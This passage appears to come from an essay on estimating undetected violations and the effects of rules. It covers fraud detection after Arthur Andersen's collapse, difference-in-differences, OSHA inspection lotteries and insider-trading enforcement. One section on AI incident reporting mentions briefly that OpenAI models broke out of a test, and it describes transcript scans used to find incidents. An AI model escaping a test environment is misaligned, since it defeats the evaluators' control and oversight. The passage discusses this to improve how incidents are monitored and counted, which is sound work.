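This estimate assumes that both lists cover the same kind of incident over the same period, and that the entries were matched correctly. If the person comparing them recognises only 8 of the 12 matches, perhaps because the journalists left out company names, the estimate rises to 150.

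The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. This usually fails, because some incidents are more conspicuous than others. Suppose there were really 180 incidents, 30 of them dramatic and 150 obscure:

| | True number | Regulator's list | Journalists' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
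| Obscure | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, which implies that 42 incidents are missing from both lists. The actual number is 122. The dramatic incidents reached both lists, and the resulting overlap made the lists look more complete than they were.

Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right answers, 30 and 150, so an analyst who knows which incidents are dramatic can fix the problem. A third list also helps, because it allows some checks on whether the other two are related. Neither remedy accounts for incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list, such as one that a company noticed and kept to itself.

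The estimate can also be too high. If firms tell the regulator about incidents in confidence, and journalists mostly find the ones that firms did not report, the lists will overlap less than they would by chance. With 6 shared incidents, the formula gives a total of 200, which could be far too many.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

The remaining method needs an event that suddenly exposes one group to far more scrutiny than another. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American accounting firms. Andersen audited about a fifth of all large public companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check closely what Andersen had approved. Journalists, analysts and investors betting on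 falling share prices also examined these companies closely.

Dyck and colleagues considered only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Managers had committed these frauds before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, so it can't have deterred them. If fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other firms, and if the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's clients, then

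share normally detected = rate exposed at other firms ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

The study covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other firms, all with assets above $750 million, and used four measures of misconduct. The counts below follow from its published totals and ratios.

| Measure | Cases at former Andersen clients | Cases at other firms | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
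| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the securities regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

The best estimate of the share of frauds that are detected combines the first two rows, because new auditors are most likely to find accounting problems. It is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large firms were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33 gives the main result, that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud each year (7 to 14 percent).

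To check whether fraud was equally common in both groups beforehand, Dyck and colleagues compared them for 1998 to 2000 on eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They repeated the comparison for frauds that surfaced in 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention should have faded. The gap disappeared for enforcement releases and corrected accounts. The ratio for shareholder lawsuits was still 0.63, but it was based on so few cases that it could easily be due to chance.

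Scrutiny surely missed some frauds, so assuming that it exposed them all overstates the normal detection rate. If new auditors and journalists caught only 80 percent of the frauds at Andersen's old clients, the normal rate would be about 27 percent rather than 33. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound.

Some errors may run the other way. A nervous new auditor might demand corrections to borderline accounts that other auditors would have left alone. If 10 of the 51 corrections at former Andersen clients were of this kind, the detection rate on that measure would be 42 percent instead of 34. "Fraud" is also a strong word here, since the lawsuits ended in settlements and no court established intent.

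The small number of cases is a bigger worry. When Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies, where Andersen had many clients, the detection rate for auditor-exposed fraud rose from 29 to 59 percent. Judging by the published ratios, this removed four of the seven Andersen cases. The rate for corrected accounts hardly changed, at 36 percent, which is reassuring, but that measure covers much milder misconduct.

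The 10 percent figure also applies a detection rate for accounting misconduct to shareholder lawsuits, which cover other things as well, such as hiding price-fixing from investors. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47 percent would lower the estimate to about 7 percent. Dyck, Morse and Zingales's 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* had estimated that a quarter of fraud was detected and that one large firm in seven committed it. Other methods mostly give somewhat higher figures than the published 10 percent. For example, a survey of finance chiefs put the share of firms that manage earnings to misrepresent their performance at 18 percent. It seems safe to say that most corporate fraud of this kind went undetected, but the exact share is much less certain.

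Even a rough estimate of undetected violations makes it possible to compare a rule's costs with its benefits, which counts of known cases don't allow. Dyck and colleagues put the cost of complying with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the accounting law that Congress passed after Enron, at $19.9 billion a year. If the share of firms committing fraud fell from 10 to 9 percent, shareholders would save about $25 billion, so the law would pay for itself. The study doesn't establish whether the law reduced fraud by that much.

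### What the methods would need from AI

The public learns of AI incidents mostly from people who choose to disclose them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the British research centre GovAI, notes that recent incidents became public only through independent researchers and disclosures by AI firms, companies breached by those firms' systems, and government evaluators. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies decide how, when and what to report. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, far more than the handful that companies had disclosed. Not every incident is a violation, so an evaluator would first have to decide which incidents broke a rule.

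Random audits would need an outsider with the right to choose what to examine. There are too few frontier developers to sample, but each has an enormous number of transcripts, or records of what its models did, that could be sampled. Serious incidents may be so rare that a random sample would miss them. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If each incident sat in a single transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them. Sampling would work better for common violations, such as employers failing to publish a required audit, or if it focused on the riskiest transcripts and the estimate was adjusted for that focus.

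To use detection-controlled estimation, a regulator would need many comparable cases, a record of who examined each, and a way of assigning cases that did not depend on how suspicious they looked. AI has one advantage over tax because any number of reviewers can read the same transcript, whereas the IRS told GAO that it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. But comparing reviewers corrects only for violations they overlook in the material they receive. Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents because, according to Anthropic, the search left out a set of transcripts it should have included.

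Capture-recapture needs lists that different people compiled separately, with a shared definition of an incident and enough detail to match entries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how far AI incident reporting is from meeting these conditions. The best-known databases are voluntary and rely on public submissions, and there was no agreed definition of an AI incident when the paper was written. Two databases that draw on the same news stories will overlap heavily, which makes the record look nearly complete and could make the estimated total too low. Confidential reports to governments may overlap with neither database, which could make the estimate too high.

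Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft that drew on the main reporting system and at least ten others, and estimated that 91 percent of collisions were reported. AI companies and outside evaluators could do something similar by searching the same transcripts independently and comparing what they found. If both searched with similar AI models, however, they would probably miss the same incidents, and their estimate of undetected violations would be too low.

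Scrutiny of AI has already jumped. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, and it urged other developers to do similar reviews. But the news reached every developer at once, and each decided for itself how hard to look, so there is no comparison group like the firms that Andersen didn't audit. A regulator could create one by choosing at random which AI systems to examine closely first, and looking only at conduct from before the announcement. It would need many systems, because even with 353 Andersen clients, four cases doubled one of the estimates.

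## Estimating what would have happened without the rule

Even if evaluators could count every violation, including undetected ones, they wouldn't know how many there would have been without the rule. They estimate that number from firms or places the rule didn't apply to, and every method of doing so depends on an assumption that may be wrong.

### Before and after

Suppose the rule on raw meat takes effect in one county, and violations fall from 40 a year to 22. Inspectors count them the same way in both years, so a change in detection doesn't explain the drop. The obvious estimate is that the rule prevented 18 violations, which assumes the county would have had 40 again without it.

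When violations fall after a rule takes effect, the rule might not have caused the fall. California voters approved a large tobacco control programme, Proposition 99, in 1988, and cigarette sales in the state then fell. But Mendez points out in *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata* that sales were already falling across the country because of rising health awareness, federal regulation and other factors. Simply comparing sales before and after the programme would count the effects of those factors as effects of the programme.

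Rules and inspections also tend to follow bad years. The economist David Levine told a congressional subcommittee that injuries at a workplace usually decline soon after a spike, whether or not an inspector visits (Levine 2012, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*). If a factory averages six injuries a year and inspectors visit only after a year with ten, the next year will probably be better, and the inspectors will seem to have prevented about four injuries even if they had no effect.

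Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is also misleading. Inspectors go to workplaces with more accidents, so inspected workplaces often have higher injury rates that the inspections didn't cause. Comparing members of voluntary schemes with other firms has the opposite bias. OSHA reported that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs had far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but Levine notes that firms need a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. If 100 average firms adopted the scheme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have low injury rates for a couple of years by chance, and only those firms could join.

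### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a neighbouring county has no such rule, and cases of the same conduct there fall from 38 to 30 over the same period. Whatever caused that fall, perhaps better refrigerators or a cool summer, probably affected the first county too.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with the rule | 40 | 22 | −18 |
| County without it | 38 | 30 | −8 |
| Estimated effect | | | −10 |

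Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

effect = (22 − 40) − (30 − 38) = −10

Violations fell by 8 in the neighboring county, so the evaluator estimates that the first county would have gone from 40 violations to 32 without the rule. By that estimate, the rule prevented 10 violations, and the other 8 would have disappeared anyway.

The two counties need parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, violations in both would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call this assumption "fundamentally untestable", since it concerns what would have happened in the first county without the rule it adopted. Evaluators can only check whether violations in the two counties moved together in earlier years. If they did so for a decade, the assumption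 is easier to believe, though it could still fail if the first county passed the rule because violations had just jumped.

The assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, stress that outcomes moving in parallel in logarithms (roughly, in percentages) can't also move in parallel in absolute numbers. This hardly matters in the example, because the neighbour's violations fell by 21 percent, and the same percentage fall from 40 gives 31.6 instead of 32. But if the first county had started at 80 and fallen to 62, subtracting numbers would still give an effect of 10, while assuming equal percentages would give an effect of about 1. The choice of unit can therefore largely determine the estimate, so an evaluator needs a reason for it.

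Anticipation can also distort the estimate, because legislatures usually pass a rule some time before it takes effect and firms may start complying early. If the county would have had 46 violations in the "before" year but 6 restaurants had already bought refrigerators for the coming rule, the true effect is 16 and the calculation still gives 10. Firms can also rush to finish something before a ban, which inflates the baseline and makes the rule look more effective than it is. The usual remedy is to take the baseline from a year before anyone knew the rule was coming.

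Spillover means that the rule also changes conduct in the comparison county. One form is displacement, in which the forbidden conduct moves to a place, product or firm that the rule does not reach. If 3 of the neighbour's 30 cases involve caterers who crossed the county line to avoid the rule, the neighbour would have fallen to 27 without them. The first county's counterfactual would then be 29, and the rule would have reduced its violations by 7. Since 3 of those 7 only moved, the rule prevented 4 violations, not the 10 that the calculation gives.

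The other form is deterrence that spreads, as when paper mills cut their pollution after a regulator fined a different mill. If the neighbour's restaurants improved because they expected the same rule, and would otherwise have had 34 cases, then the rule prevented 14 violations in the first county and 4 next door, so the estimate of 10 is far too low. A comparison group close enough to share the same trends is often close enough to be affected by the spillover. I know of no general way around this except to try several comparison groups and see whether the estimate changes.

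### Effects that change over time

A before-and-after comparison can credit a rule with a change it may not have caused. Between 1969 and 1985 many American states began to let one spouse obtain a divorce without the other's consent, and the national divorce rate rose from around 3 per thousand people in the late 1960s to over 5 by 1980. But when Abadie and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to the states, they estimated that the reforms changed the rate by −0.22 per thousand, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

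They then estimated the effect separately for each year before and after a state's reform, a method called an event study. Divorces rose by about 0.3 per thousand for the first seven years, then dropped, and ended up roughly 0.4 per thousand below where they would have been without the reform. The single estimate was close to zero because it averaged the rise and the fall. Couples who had been waiting for the law to change may have divorced quickly, leaving fewer to do so later.

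A rule whose effect changes over time causes more trouble when places adopt it on different dates, as states usually do and as countries did with insider-trading law. Suppose two states would each have 40 violations a year without a rule. The rule prevents 5 violations in its first year and 15 in its second, as inspectors learn the job. State A adopts it in year 2 and state B in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
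|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| State B | 40 | 40 | 35 |

For decades the standard approach was a two-way fixed effects regression, which allows for constant differences between states and changes shared by all states in each year, and estimates a single effect for the rule. Here that estimate is exactly zero, although the rule cut violations in every state and year where it applied.

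Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed where such results come from. The regression estimate is a weighted average of all the two-place, two-period comparisons in the data, and here there are two. From year 1 to year 2, violations fall by 5 in A and don't change in B, so the first comparison correctly gives −5. From year 2 to year 3, B adopts the rule and its violations fall by 5, but A's fall by 10 because its own rule is getting stronger, so B's rule appears to have added 5 violations. The average of −5 and +5 is zero. A was a bad comparison for B because the rule was already changing A's violations.

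Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid this by estimating an effect for each group of adopters in each year, comparing them only with places that haven't yet adopted the rule, and then averaging the effects. With just A and B, this method recovers only the −5 for A in year 2, because both states have the rule by year 3. With a third state, C, that never adopts the rule and stays at 40, the method recovers all three effects (−5, −15 and −5), an average of 8.3 fewer violations a year.

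Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, examined how much this problem affects published research. He used AI agents to redo 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers with the newer methods. The sign flipped in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons, but much of that was noise. Hull estimates a 0.7 to 2.4 percent chance that the old regression gives a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign. Abadie and colleagues also think the problem is unlikely to undermine most studies in practice.

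The problem looks worse in business research. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, ran the same test on 355 estimates from 40 papers, and the sign flipped in 18 to 25 percent of comparisons. Disagreements were concentrated in a few papers, in data where firms enter and leave, and in studies where every firm eventually gets the treatment. The sample is small enough that one paper can shift the results. Still, studies of how rules affect companies often have those features, so I would want to see results from the newer methods before trusting an older estimate.

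### Building a comparison from several places

When only one place adopts a rule and no single neighbour resembles it, researchers can use synthetic control. This method combines several other places into one comparison, weighted so that together they match the regulated place as it was before the rule.

Say a state had 44 violations two years before its rule and 40 the year before. State X had 48 and then 44, and state Y had 32 and then 28. Neither state matches the regulated one, but a weighted average of three parts X and one part Y does, with 44 and then 40. In the year after the rule, X has 34 violations and Y has 26, so the weighted average is 32. The regulated state has 22, so the estimated effect is again −10. Real applications match on more years and usually on other characteristics as well.

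The best-known application is to Proposition 99, California's tobacco control programme. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller built a synthetic California from other states and estimated that by 2000 annual cigarette sales were about 26 packs per person lower than they would have been without the programme. Sales are an imperfect measure of smoking, because the state's figures miss cigarettes that Californians buy in Nevada.

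The evaluator has to assume that a mixture that tracked the state before the rule would have kept tracking it if the rule had never been adopted. That is more plausible when the match covers a long period. With forty candidate states and three years of history, some mixture will fit by luck, and there is no reason to expect it to keep fitting. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) treats this over-fitting as a source of bias, and much of its advice is about preventing it. The evaluator can also repeat the procedure for every state that didn't adopt the rule. If "effects" of 10 are common among those states, an estimate of 10 for the state with the rule is weak evidence that the rule worked.

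The method can also fail when the regulated place is too unusual. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so if the regulated state had 60 violations and no other state had more than 48, no weighted average of the other states would match it. Frontier AI rules have this problem from the start because they cover a handful of very large companies.

### Just above and just below a threshold

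Many rules apply only above a certain size. If a rule covers firms with 50 or more employees, an evaluator can compare firms just above that line with firms just below it, which should be similar except that the rule doesn't apply to them. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, and the study of OSHA press releases used it at the $40,000 fine cutoff.

Comparing firms just above and just below a rule's size threshold works only if firms can't choose which side they are on, and they often can when the threshold is a number of employees. Suppose a rule covers firms with 50 or more employees. Without it, 100 firms would have 50 to 54 employees, another 100 would have 45 to 49, and 40 firms in each group would do what the rule forbids. The rule stops none of them, but 30 of the 40 offenders above the threshold keep their staff at 49 to stay exempt. There are now 70 firms above the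 threshold, of which 10 offend (14 percent), and 130 below it, of which 70 offend (54 percent). An evaluator comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that the rule reduced the offending rate by 40 percentage points.

Before comparing firms, evaluators look for a cluster at 49 employees and a gap at 50, which would be hard to explain without this kind of avoidance. They can also group firms by the size they were before the rule was announced. In the example, this puts the 30 firms back in the larger group, and the misleading difference in conduct disappears.

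Even a well-executed threshold comparison measures a rule's effect only on firms near the threshold. The response of a firm with 50 employees is a poor guide to that of a firm with 5,000, and the largest firms may do most of the harm.

### Choosing whom to inspect by lottery

If an agency randomly chooses which workplaces to inspect, most of these worries go away. The inspected and uninspected workplaces then differ only by chance, and those differences average out when there are enough workplaces.

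From 1996 to 2006 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this as a natural experiment and published the results in *Science* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012). They compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 that were eligible but not inspected, all with a single site and at least ten employees. They matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees when several qualified.

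The study counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that OSHA requires employers to keep. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and demand better ones, so an inspection can raise recorded injuries without raising real ones. In the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

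Injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent at the inspected firms relative to the others. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Both estimates are rather imprecise. The published 95 percent intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2 to 16 percent for injuries and about 8 to 40 percent for costs.

Critics of OSHA call it a job-killer, so the researchers also looked at how the firms fared as businesses:

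| | Estimated effect of inspection | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the comparison firms, a difference that could easily be chance. Credit ratings hardly changed. "No detectable job loss" is a fair description, and the confidence interval for employment excludes a loss of more than half a percent. The sales estimates are much less precise and are compatible with a fall of 8 percent.

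Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000. The firms' compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26 percent fall would save about $33,000 over five years. The other two-thirds or more of the estimate relies on weak evidence, an insurer's survey in which 56 percent of executives said that each dollar of direct injury cost brings between $2 and $5 of indirect cost, such as lost production. Using the 9.4 percent fall in injuries instead of the fall in costs would lower the range to roughly $36,000 to $71,000.

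The study is also a little less of an experiment than its title suggests. The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had randomly drawn firms to inspect, so they couldn't identify the firms that weren't drawn and instead chose similar uninspected firms for comparison. Some of those may have been drawn but not inspected, since inspectors had some discretion. The Department of Labor's review therefore classed the paper as a well-conducted nonexperimental study and rated its causal evidence "moderate". It is effectively a difference-in-differences study with an unusually good comparison group, and injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

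The same team later studied a federal programme in which they knew which workplaces had lost the inspection lottery. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen for inspection cut injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3 percent over about four years. About 80 percent of the chosen workplaces were actually inspected, so the effect of an inspection was about 4 percent, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The estimate may be slightly too low, because OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces it hadn't chosen within the next three years.

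I would put more weight on the federal figure, which comes from a real lottery and a sample sixteen times as large. It also falls within California's interval, so the studies don't conflict. A small effect can still be worthwhile. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or a little over $4,000 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent to fix hazards.

Neither lottery can show how much effect the prospect of inspection has. In California, the inspected firms and the comparison firms were all in dangerous industries where Cal/OSHA might inspect. Suppose that this threat alone had cut injuries at every such firm from 10 a year to 8, and that an actual inspection then cut them to 7.2. The study would find a 10 percent effect, while the programme as a whole had reduced injuries at the inspected firms by 28 percent. Levine says that the method doesn't measure the threat's effect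 on other workplaces, or the costs and benefits of rules that firms obey without being inspected.

The results also do not carry over to firms that were not eligible for random selection. A firm with six employees, or an office in a safe industry, might have few hazards for an inspector to find. A workplace that inspectors visit after a complaint or a death might have many more, and about half of American safety inspections start that way. Levine estimates that inspections nationwide could avert as much as $22 billion a year in injury costs, but he assumes that they all work as well as California's random ones and describes the figure as very rough.

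To measure the effect of the threat of inspection, an agency would have to randomize the threat, for instance by announcing that it will inspect in some counties and not in others, and then compare all the firms in each group. It would have to tell employers in dangerous industries that they won't be inspected, and few safety agencies would want to defend that after a serious accident.

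## What securities enforcement changed

Few agencies choose whom to inspect at random, so most evidence about enforcement comes from weaker comparisons. Securities law allows many such comparisons because stock markets record prices for thousands of companies every day, and those prices move whether or not a regulator has noticed anything wrong.

Violations of securities law continue. Insider trading means buying or selling shares on the basis of important information that the public doesn't have. US authorities use a 1934 statute against it, yet *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021) estimates that it still occurs before about one in five US mergers and acquisitions and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements. Securities fraud seems common too, if the estimate from Arthur Andersen's collapse is right. It puts the share of large companies committing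 fraud each year at about a tenth. Neither figure shows whether enforcement works, because neither is compared with how common violations would be without it.

### Laws that nobody had used

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, asked the stock exchange and the national regulator of every country with a stock market when the country had banned insider trading and when it had first prosecuted anyone for it. They got answers for all 103 countries, current to the end of 1998.

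| | Countries with a stock market | With an insider-trading law | With at least one prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Emerging | 81 | 65 | 20 |
| All | 103 | 87 | 38 |

Forty-nine countries had a law but had never prosecuted anyone under it. Before 1990, only 34 countries had a law, and nine of them had prosecuted anyone. The first prosecution could come long after the law was passed. It took 27 years in the United States, which brought its first case in 1961, and 23 years in Malaysia.

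Bhattacharya and Daouk studied the cost of equity, the yearly return that investors demand for holding a country's shares. Unrestricted insider trading could raise it. Dealers who keep losing money to better-informed traders protect themselves by buying at lower prices and selling at higher ones, and other investors want a higher return to make up for the worse prices. But Manne argued in 1966 that insider trading makes prices more accurate, in which case banning it could raise the cost of equity.

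Bhattacharya and Daouk compared each country with itself before and after its law and its first prosecution, using monthly data that began in 1969 for some countries. Passing a law had no statistically significant effect on the cost of equity once they allowed for countries opening their markets to foreign investors, which also lowers that cost. The cost fell after the first prosecution, mainly in emerging markets. The size of the fall depends heavily on the method. The annual cost fell by about 7 percentage points using a model that adjusts for risk, about 6 using dividends, and about 0.3 using countries' credit ratings.

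If a company pays $10 a share every year forever, investors who demand a 20 percent return will pay $50 for a share. A fall of 7 percentage points in the return they demand would raise the price to about $77, and a fall of 0.3 points would raise it to less than $51.

The dividend result also disappeared when Bhattacharya and Daouk used a second statistical method that doesn't treat countries as independent of each other, though the risk-adjusted result survived. The lack of a statistically significant result for enactment doesn't mean that it had no effect. The dividend data pointed to a fall of about 2 points after a law passed, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

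Bhattacharya and Daouk argue that even one prosecution matters because it shows everyone that the chance of prosecution is no longer zero. They could barely test this because they had full prosecution histories for only three countries.

### Reforms that arrive together

A country may begin prosecuting insiders while it is also cleaning up its courts and modernising its stock exchange, and those reforms may lower the cost of equity. Bhattacharya and Daouk saw a hint of this in their own results. Countries' credit ratings, which came from a survey of bankers, also rose after the first prosecution, and there is no obvious reason why one insider-trading case would make a country a better borrower. They suspected that both changes reflected a market becoming more attractive to outsiders, and they did not claim that prosecution caused the fall in the cost of equity. Governments may also prosecute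 when the cost of equity is unusually high, in which case it would probably fall afterwards anyway.

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, tried to address both problems. They jointly estimated equations for the cost of equity, whether a country had a law, and whether it enforced that law. The last two equations depended on the past cost of equity and on monthly ratings of the country's corruption, law and order, and bureaucracy.

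The objection had some merit, because countries were more likely to pass and enforce these laws when law and order or the bureaucracy improved. After allowing for that, Bhattacharya and Daouk still found a lower cost of equity in countries that enforced their laws. They also found that passing a law without enforcing it raised the cost of equity in emerging markets but made no significant difference in developed countries.

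Their explanation is that some people obey a law that nobody enforces. Suppose ten insiders each make $100,000 a year from trading on rough information, and precise information would cost each of them $200,000, so none of them buys it. If an unenforced ban persuades seven to stop and the other three share the same $1 million, each of the three makes about $333,000 and can afford the precise information. The people they trade against may then lose more than they did before the ban.

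This second finding is less secure than the first. Ratings of corruption and bureaucracy are crude, and the estimated effect of the law or the prosecution still includes the effect of any reform that the ratings miss. Bhattacharya and Daouk also replaced the "emerging market" label with more direct measures of how many people obey the law. Corruption and the intensity of capital controls gave a similar pattern, but trust, foreign ownership and the protection of minority shareholders gave no significant results.

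Whether enforcement shows a benefit also depends on the outcome measured. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness* covers 48 countries from 1980 to 2003. After a country's first enforcement, share prices carried more company-specific information in developed markets but not in emerging ones. Bhattacharya and Daouk had found most of the fall in the cost of equity in emerging markets.

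### One rule, 26 countries

A better test would have many countries adopt the same rule at different times, for reasons unrelated to their stock markets. The European Union came close to providing one with two directives, each of which took effect in a member state only when that state wrote it into national law. The Market Abuse Directive, passed in 2003, covered insider trading and market manipulation, and member states put it into law between April 2004 and January 2007. The Transparency Directive, passed in 2004, covered what companies must disclose, and member states put it into law between January 2007 and August 2009.

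Both directives mostly strengthened the enforcement of rules that already existed. The EU had told its members in 1989 to ban insider trading. The new directive required each member to give an authority the job of policing the ban and the powers to investigate.

*Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2011) used the staggered dates for a difference-in-differences comparison of liquidity, meaning how cheaply investors can buy or sell a share without moving its price. Liquidity rose by around 10 percent after each directive, which saved investors between $130,000 and $430,000 a year in trading costs for the average company.

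It seems unlikely that governments timed their laws to suit their markets, which would have made the comparison misleading. In Britain, the observable part of the lawmaking process took more than a year, too long for anyone to time a law to a future rise in liquidity, and countries that were slow with one directive tended to be slow with the next. Liquidity was not significantly higher in the year before a directive took effect. It rose around that date and stayed at the higher level. This pattern also eases a worry about older methods of comparing countries that adopt a rule at different times, which go wrong mainly when the rule's effect keeps growing. Christensen and colleagues reran the analysis 500 times with invented dates, and no run produced an effect as large as the real one.

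Countries with a strong regulatory record gained more than countries with a weak one, even though the weak ones had more catching up to do. Countries that gave their supervisors more staff and power and set stricter penalties also gained more. Countries with a weak record that also had weak supervision and penalties gained nothing. The law was meant to make European markets more alike, but it seems to have made them less alike. This part of the study is open to the old objection that something other than enforcement explains the gains, because a country that staffs its regulator well probably does other things well too.

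Liquidity improved before any regulator had brought a case under the new regime. Investors could see supervisors gaining staff and powers, and may have expected them to use both. So the first prosecution is probably only one of several ways a government can convince people that it will enforce a law.

### Prices before the news

Liquidity and the cost of equity reflect how investors feel about a market. For more direct evidence of what insiders do, researchers look at share prices just before news becomes public.

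If a company's shares cost $100 a month before somebody offers to buy it for $130 a share, and $112 the day before the offer is announced, the $12 rise is called the run-up. Insider trading may have caused some of it, but so may rumours and good guesses, so the size of a run-up is weak evidence of insider trading. A change in run-ups when enforcement changes is better evidence, as long as the rumours haven't changed as well.

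Del Guercio, Odders-White and Ready (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Enforcement Intensity*, found that price run-ups before takeover bids and earnings announcements were smaller when the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had more resources for enforcement. The gap between buying and selling prices was also narrower. In civil cases that the SEC filed from 2003 to 2011, they also found that insiders moved prices much less on the days they traded than insiders had in the 1980s, which fits a greater fear of prosecution.

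The run-up evidence is the stronger of the two, because it covers all bids and announcements, including those where nobody caught an insider. Its weakness is that the SEC's resources are a single national figure, so anything else that changed along with them could produce the same correlation.

*Do SEC Detections Deter Insider Trading?* examines what happened after 398 episodes that the SEC detected publicly, comparing the firms involved with their industry peers and with firms in remote industries. Run-ups before earnings announcements fell by 0.7 percent among firms close to the detected case. *Short memories?* (2020) found that tougher sanctions changed insiders' behaviour for only about 24 months, and that an enforcement action had more effect when it followed a long quiet period.

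However, researchers writing in ProMarket, an online publication based at the University of Chicago, report that after the SEC announced an action against one company, insiders at peer companies became more likely to exploit private information. This finding directly challenges the idea that each case deters the rest of the industry. It may differ from the run-up evidence partly because the two cover different people, since a run-up can come from anyone with a tip and not just from a company's own insiders.

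Insiders may also adapt. Pagnotta (2023), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, collected data from 530 SEC investigations and examined two events that raised the penalties insiders could expect. Insiders responded by trading less aggressively, trading earlier, and concentrating on more valuable tips. Trading less aggressively is a real reduction in the violation, even though the violation continues. Trading earlier makes run-ups harder to measure. If the measurement starts 20 days before the news and insiders move their purchases to 25 days before, the measured run-up shrinks even though the same people bought the same shares.

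The way profit is measured can change whether enforcement appears to work. In *Perks or Peanuts*, corporate insiders' percentage returns on their trades fell when enforcement was more intense, but their dollar profits did not always fall significantly.

### Distance from the regulator

Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, found that companies closer to SEC offices were less likely to restate their accounts (correct figures they had already published). Companies in areas where the SEC had been more active in the past were also less likely to restate.

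Kedia and Rajgopal also found that the SEC was more likely to investigate companies near its offices. This strengthens the case for deterrence, because extra scrutiny should expose more bad accounts. If companies behaved the same everywhere, those near an SEC office ought to restate more often. But the SEC didn't place its offices at random, and companies in big financial centres may be in different industries and use different auditors from companies elsewhere.

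Office closures partly avoid this problem. When the SEC closed its Houston and Seattle offices, some companies that had not moved were left farther from the nearest office. *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* (2017) reports that insider trading at those companies then increased significantly compared with similar companies the closures did not affect. The figures come from the SEC's own case announcements, and with fewer staff nearby the agency presumably caught a smaller share of violations, so the true increase may have been larger. However, the evidence comes from only two closures, and something else happening in Houston or Seattle at the time could have caused the increase.

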